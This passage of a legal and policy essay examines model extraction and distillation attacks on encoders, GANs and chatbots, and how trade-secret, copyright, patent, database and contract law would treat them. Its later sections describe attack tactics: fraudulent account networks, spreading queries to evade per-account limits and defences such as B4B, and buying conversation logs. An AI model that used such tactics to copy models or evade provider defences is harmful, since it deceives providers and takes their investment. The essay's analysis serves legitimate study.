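It is unclear from either account whether the filter was a GAN, though it did the same job as the model that Szyller and colleagues copied in their anime experiment. The more important difference is that Yiruike took the weights. If it had trained a new network on the filter's pictures, starting from random weights, the layers would not have matched and Douyin would not have had its best evidence. Other parts of the reasoning could still apply to such a copy, including the saved investment, the quick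 launch and the shared users. The expectation that an accused company show its own development work could also apply, since a company that trained honestly should have the data and the training records.

### Trade secrets and reverse engineering

The weights of a private model plausibly qualify as a trade secret in the US and the EU. But someone who trains a copy never obtains the weights, and both legal systems let people work out a secret by studying a product. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 excludes reverse engineering from the "improper means" of acquiring a secret. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, treats observing, studying, disassembling or testing a lawfully held or publicly available product as a lawful way to acquire a secret.

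The EU rule covers only people who have no legally valid duty to limit how they acquire the secret, and according to the directive's preamble, parties may agree otherwise by contract. An encoder's owner in the EU can therefore argue that its terms of service made the study unlawful. The US definition has no such wording, although it does count breaching a duty to maintain secrecy as improper.

In *Learning or Extraction?*, a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, law student Tiwari (2026) sees a possible trade-secret argument for US owners in *Compulife v. Newman*. The defendants there had a hacker scrape 43 million insurance quotes from Compulife's public website and built a competing service. Although anyone could look up a single quote, the appeals court accepted in 2020 that the whole database could be a trade secret and that "using a bot to collect an otherwise infeasible amount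 of data" could be improper. In 2024 it affirmed that the scraping was improper.

Tiwari distinguishes this scraping from copying a model, because a public website gives visitors only implicit permission to look things up, while a paying customer has express permission to send queries. The 2024 court also observed that the defendants couldn't have done the scraping without copying the order of Compulife's copyrighted code.

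The argument that extraction is improper because of its scale is weaker still for encoders. Companies use programs to buy vectors in bulk, so an ordinary user could match a thief's volume, and a thief may send fewer pictures than an honest customer. Tiwari wants Congress to extend "improper means" to large-scale extraction through authorised access, and argues that volume, pattern and purpose distinguish it from ordinary use. Only purpose would distinguish a theft on the scale of StolenEncoder, and a court would have to infer that purpose from what the buyer did with the vectors afterwards.

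### Copyright, patents and database rights

In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court held that copyright requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Tiwari concludes that the outputs a copier collects have no copyright protection. That goes further than the decision, because Thaler had named a machine as the sole author of his picture. A person who shapes a generated image enough may still have a claim, but that person would usually be the customer. A face generated from random numbers has little or no human authorship, and a feature vector is a list of measurements rather than expression. When a service redraws a customer's selfie, any rights in the photograph belong to whoever took it.

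Even if a generator's images were protected by copyright, a copier might argue that training on them was fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal court in California found that training a language model on lawfully obtained books was fair use, but keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. The court reasoned that the model did things no single book could do. A copied generator does the same thing as the original for the same customers, so that reasoning would help the copier much less.

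The same objection arises for the weights, because an optimisation program set them, not a person. Even if owners overcame it, copyright in the weights would help them little, because an extracted copy reproduces the model's behaviour with different weights. US copyright law excludes processes and methods of operation, and the EU's Court of Justice held in *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012) that copyright in a computer program does not cover its functionality.

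A patent would bind people who have no contract with the owner, including those who bought a model's outputs second-hand. But it covers only what its claims describe, and a copier can usually avoid them. Copying an encoder doesn't require repeating the owner's self-supervised training, and the copy can use a well-known public architecture. The owner also has to publish the invention to get the patent. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), a US appeals court held that applying generic machine learning to a new kind of data is not patentable in itself, and the European Patent Convention excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such". If someone invents a training method that prevents extraction, a patent on it would be worth more than one on the encoder.

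The EU also has a database right, created in 1996 for people who invest substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents. It forbids others to extract a substantial part of those contents. The Court of Justice ruled in 2004, in a dispute over horse-racing data, that investment in creating the contents doesn't count. A company that has stored millions of vectors or generated pictures created those contents itself, so what it spent on creating them doesn't qualify. The right might protect its collection of training photographs, but an ordinary extraction attack doesn't copy them. Only makers based in the EU, or in countries with an agreement, can claim the right, and the US has no equivalent.

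### What the customer agreed to

Contract is the most direct tool, as Tiwari says, because the major providers forbid customers to train competing systems on their outputs. OpenAI's 2023 business terms banned using outputs to develop AI models that "compete with our products and services", but let customers develop models for classifying or organising data, with embeddings given as an example, as long as they didn't distribute or sell those models. Under that exception, a company could apparently have trained a private substitute for OpenAI's text encoder to search its own archive. Google's 2025 terms for its Gemini interface also barred customers from developing competing models.

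A contract binds only the people who accept it. Tiwari points out that a competitor can buy collected outputs from a broker, or route queries through an intermediary, without breaching any contract it signed. Published collections of outputs have the same effect, even when no one is trying to evade a contract. *Echo-4o* released its GPT-4o images publicly, and people who train on them have not necessarily agreed to OpenAI's terms.

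US and EU law may also differ on whether such a ban is enforceable. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal court in California dismissed claims, including breach of contract, over the scraping of public posts, partly because they would have given X control over material in which it held no copyright. A copier could make the same argument about images or vectors that have no copyright. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), however, the EU's Court of Justice held that when a database has neither copyright nor the special database right, EU database law doesn't stop its owner from restricting use by contract.

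Owners sometimes consider using the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US law against hacking. Tiwari thinks it doesn't cover a customer with a valid key who uses the service as designed but for a purpose the provider dislikes. *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) supports this view, since the Supreme Court held that a person allowed to access information doesn't break this law by accessing it for a forbidden reason. This reasoning doesn't extend to customers who use false identities or reopen accounts after a ban.

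### The disputes over language models

The largest public accusations of copying models through their outputs concern chatbots. In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said this broke its terms of service and its ban on use from China. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar complaint about ChatGPT to a US House committee the same month, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Accuses 3 Chinese Companies Of Mass AI Data Harvesting*. China rejected such claims and threatened "countermeasures" if the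 US used them as a pretext to hold back Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

These are allegations by Anthropic, the injured party. It says it matched the accounts to each company through IP addresses, request metadata and other technical traces, but outsiders can't check this. The Hacker News writes that it is illegal for competitors to acquire capabilities this way, but Tiwari's review of the case law supports only the description "not obviously illegal" and cites no ruling on distillation itself.

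The governmental response so far has come from Congress and the security agencies:

| When | Measure | Content | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | directed at foreign copiers | the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to report it |
| August 2026 | BLADE Act | directed at foreign copiers | with the Senate Banking Committee |
| September 2026 | Joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI | calls industrial-scale distillation by six Chinese companies a national security threat | published |
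| October 2026 | AI Cyber Defense Act | would have the standards agency NIST define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards against them | with the House science committee |

The first three rows follow Tiwari, and the last follows The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026). Zhou (2026) notes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that, by mid-October, the executive branch had neither placed the accused companies on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, nor issued a comprehensive policy on distillation. Because the first two bills cover only foreign adversaries and entities of concern, neither would help an American seller of vectors against an American copier. The NIST definition could matter more to owners of encoders and generators if it covers vectors and pictures.

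The tactics carry over to other models more readily than the laws do. Sixteen million exchanges spread evenly over 24,000 accounts come to about 670 each. At that rate a thief could collect the 50,000 pictures used in Hu and Pang's attack with 75 accounts, and the 5,000 Clarifai vectors with 8. Anthropic described one reselling network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. A limit per account would hardly slow such a network, and a defence like B4B, which tracks the variety of each account's pictures, would have little to measure. Copiers can also do without accounts of their own. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign companies have been buying logs of other people's conversations from legitimate accounts.

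Countermeasures for chatbots transfer less well to encoders and GANs. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave the company's own estimate, based on early evidence, that its new methods had cut the data copiers harvest by around 90 to 99%. One of the methods, as Zhou describes it, stops users from editing the conversation history, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. A chatbot's owner can hide the reasoning and still sell the answer, but encoder and GAN owners have only the vector or the picture to sell.

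### Copying as competition

Copying from outputs is also an ordinary way to learn from a competitor. Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" but objects when competitors use it without permission. *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) asks whether distillation is theft or just learning if the outputs have no copyright. The word "freeriding" in the title of *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) describes the complaint fairly well, but free-riding is not in itself unlawful. The law tolerates reverse engineering partly because a secret lasts as long as its owner can keep it. If nobody were allowed to work it out from the product, the owner would have something like a patent with no expiry date and no duty to publish.

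Critics also point to how the owners built their own models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* notes that Anthropic defended its training on copyrighted books as fair use and agreed to pay $1.5 billion over claims that it had pirated some of them. Owners of image models can face the same criticism. OpenAI trained CLIP on pictures and captions from the internet, and the GANs in Hu and Pang's experiments learned from photographs of celebrities. An owner who says that learning from other people's pictures is not copying needs to explain why learning from the pictures its own model generates would be copying.

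There is a reason to protect model owners against copying, though it covers only some cases. A rival who sells copied vectors to CLIP's users takes customers directly, while a photographer whose picture helped to train CLIP can still sell photographs. The case for protection is strongest for small owners with specialised data. Meta and Google can give away good encoders because they earn their money elsewhere. A company that sells one stain-conversion model for microscope slides can't, and if anyone can copy the model from a single published example, the company may decide not to publish any examples, or not to build the model.

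A broad ban on extraction would hurt research. Owners know from academic attacks such as StolenEncoder that 2,500 queries can be enough to copy an encoder, and the researchers sent the same queries a thief would. Tiwari's proposed statute would exempt legitimate research, interoperability testing and competitive benchmarking.

Using false accounts is hard to defend on any of these grounds, because deceiving the seller is wrong whatever the buyer does with the outputs. When there is no deception, people's views depend a good deal on who is copying whom. Tom's Hardware repeats a *South China Morning Post* claim that the American company Thinking Machines used other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its model Inkling.
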